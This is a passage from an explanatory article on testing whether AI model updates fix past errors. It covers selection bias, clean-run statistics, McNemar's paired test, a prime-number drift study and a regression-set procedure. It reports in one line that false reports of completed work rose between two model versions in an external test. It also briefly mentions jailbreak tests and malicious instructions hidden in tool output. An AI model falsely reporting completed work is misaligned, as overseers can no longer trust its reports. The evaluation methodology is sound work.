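Even if the old model is rerun, choosing prompts because it failed them favors the new model. Suppose two equally good models each always fail 100 out of 1,000 prompts, and only 10 of these failures are shared. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails all 100 again and the new one fails 10. The new model looks 90% better, but the old model would look 90% better on a test made up of the new model's failures. Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of different models, so real models can differ in this way.

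OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Earlier models do worse on that test partly because attackers designed its prompts to defeat them. In the flagged test, the size of the bias depends on how many of the conversations came from the baseline model. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models".

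A sample that doesn't depend on either model's failures avoids the problem. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on ordinary requests that call for many facts and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The model improved on both sets, and Claimer reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the second. These results make it less likely that the model's gain on flagged conversations came only from selection, although these prompts were not a random sample either.

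If developers also train a model on the conversations they later use as a test, it might answer the flagged questions correctly but fail on similar ones. OpenAI's descriptions of the flagged test don't mention whether it keeps these conversations out of training. OpenAI does give this information in the GPT-5.4 card for another test, which covers malicious instructions hidden in emails and other tool output. The prompts for that test came from the same data as the training examples, so OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how well the model handles new attacks.

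### How many clean runs are enough?

If an error occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with n runs without the error. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Error rate could still be as high as (95% bound) | Chance of missing an error that occurs in 5% of runs |
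|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

(The simple formula gives 15% for 20 runs and is too rough to use for 5.)

Twenty runs without an error are strong evidence that a common error has become rarer. If the old model failed 40% of the time, a model with the same failure rate would pass all 20 runs about once in 27,000 attempts. But 20 passes are weak evidence of improvement if the old model failed only 5% of the time.

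Three hundred runs of one prompt can show that the error is rare for that prompt, but not for other wordings. To estimate the error rate across a subject, a tester needs many different questions, and adding more questions improves the estimate more than running each one a hundred times.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Some prompts are much harder than others, so if two versions answer different prompts, luck in the selection can hide a real change. In a *paired comparison*, both versions answer the same prompts, and the tester looks at where their results differ. For example, with 200 prompts:

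| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 116 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 40 |

The old version got 70 of the 200 prompts wrong and the new one got 54 wrong. Both versions had the same result on 156 prompts, so McNemar's test compares them using only the other 44. The new version was right on 30 of these and the old version on 14. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the figures had come from two separate samples of 200 prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. OpenAI used McNemar's test to compare how GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor handled disallowed requests.

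The table also contains 14 prompts that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. An overall error rate doesn't show these regressions, but users who relied on the old answers will notice them. Because each prompt was run only once, some of the 14 are probably random variation. The tester should rerun those prompts several times on both versions before concluding that the update broke anything.

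Detecting a change as small as GPT-5.5's 3% requires a very large test. If 40% of the old model's answers contained errors, a 3% fall would be only 1.2 percentage points. If the two models also had different results on a fifth of the prompts, a paired test would need roughly 11,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of conversations, so I wouldn't treat the 3% as clearly different from zero.

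Testing many categories is also a problem because some will appear to change by chance. When OpenAI simulated ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, it counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, about one would appear significant on average. One reported improvement was a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty, which is directly relevant to over-confidence. I would want to see that result repeated before relying on it.

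### An early warning about changes between versions

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made this problem widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

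Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out serious problems with the grading. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics. The June version nearly always answered that a number was not prime, so its low score reflected a change in its default answer more than the loss of a skill. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the program from running when the testers submitted the whole reply. A person would have copied only the code between the marks.

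Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and found that accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51%, which is close to guessing. GPT-4's behaviour on these questions had changed, but the first test greatly exaggerated the change. The dispute shows why testers need to read some of the failed answers before reporting that a model has become worse. If software expects bare code, its regression test should still count formatting marks as a failure, but label them separately from faulty programming.

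Models can still change without a new name. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 49% for the August version and 52% for the October one. If OpenAI used the full question set, a gap this large would rarely occur by chance. A tester who recorded only "GPT-5" would have combined results from two different models.

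### A procedure for checking whether an error returns

A *regression set* is a fixed collection of past failures that testers rerun on every new version. OpenAI uses this approach for security as well as for facts. It says in the Astra card that it retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A smaller organisation can do the same for the museum's closing day in six steps.

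1. Record the exact prompt, including any earlier turns and saved notes, along with the date, the model version, the settings and whether search was on. Save the wrong answer and the evidence that it is wrong. If the correct answer may change, as opening hours do, note when somebody last checked it.
2. Decide what kind of error it is. "Monday" could be an outdated fact, a guess, or a misreading of the museum's website. If the website was in the model's input and gave the right day, better search won't help.
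3. Run the old version again in fresh conversations, perhaps 20 times. If it gives the wrong day in 8 of them, the error rate to beat is about 40%. If it never repeats the error, the original failure may have been rare, and a clean result from the new version will say very little.
4. Add variants that the developer has not seen. These should include several paraphrases, because an error can depend on the wording, and questions about other museums. If the new version gets only the original question right, the developer may have fixed one answer without fixing the cause.
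5. Run the old and new versions on all of these prompts, on the same day and with the same tools. Have people or a grading model mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and repeats of the flagged error separately, and list the prompts that only the new version gets wrong.
6. Keep the case in the set after it passes. Later training can bring an error back, and false reports of completed work did become more common between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Apollo's test. Add new failures and a fresh sample of ordinary questions at each release, because a set made only of old failures becomes easier over time and won't reveal new kinds of error.
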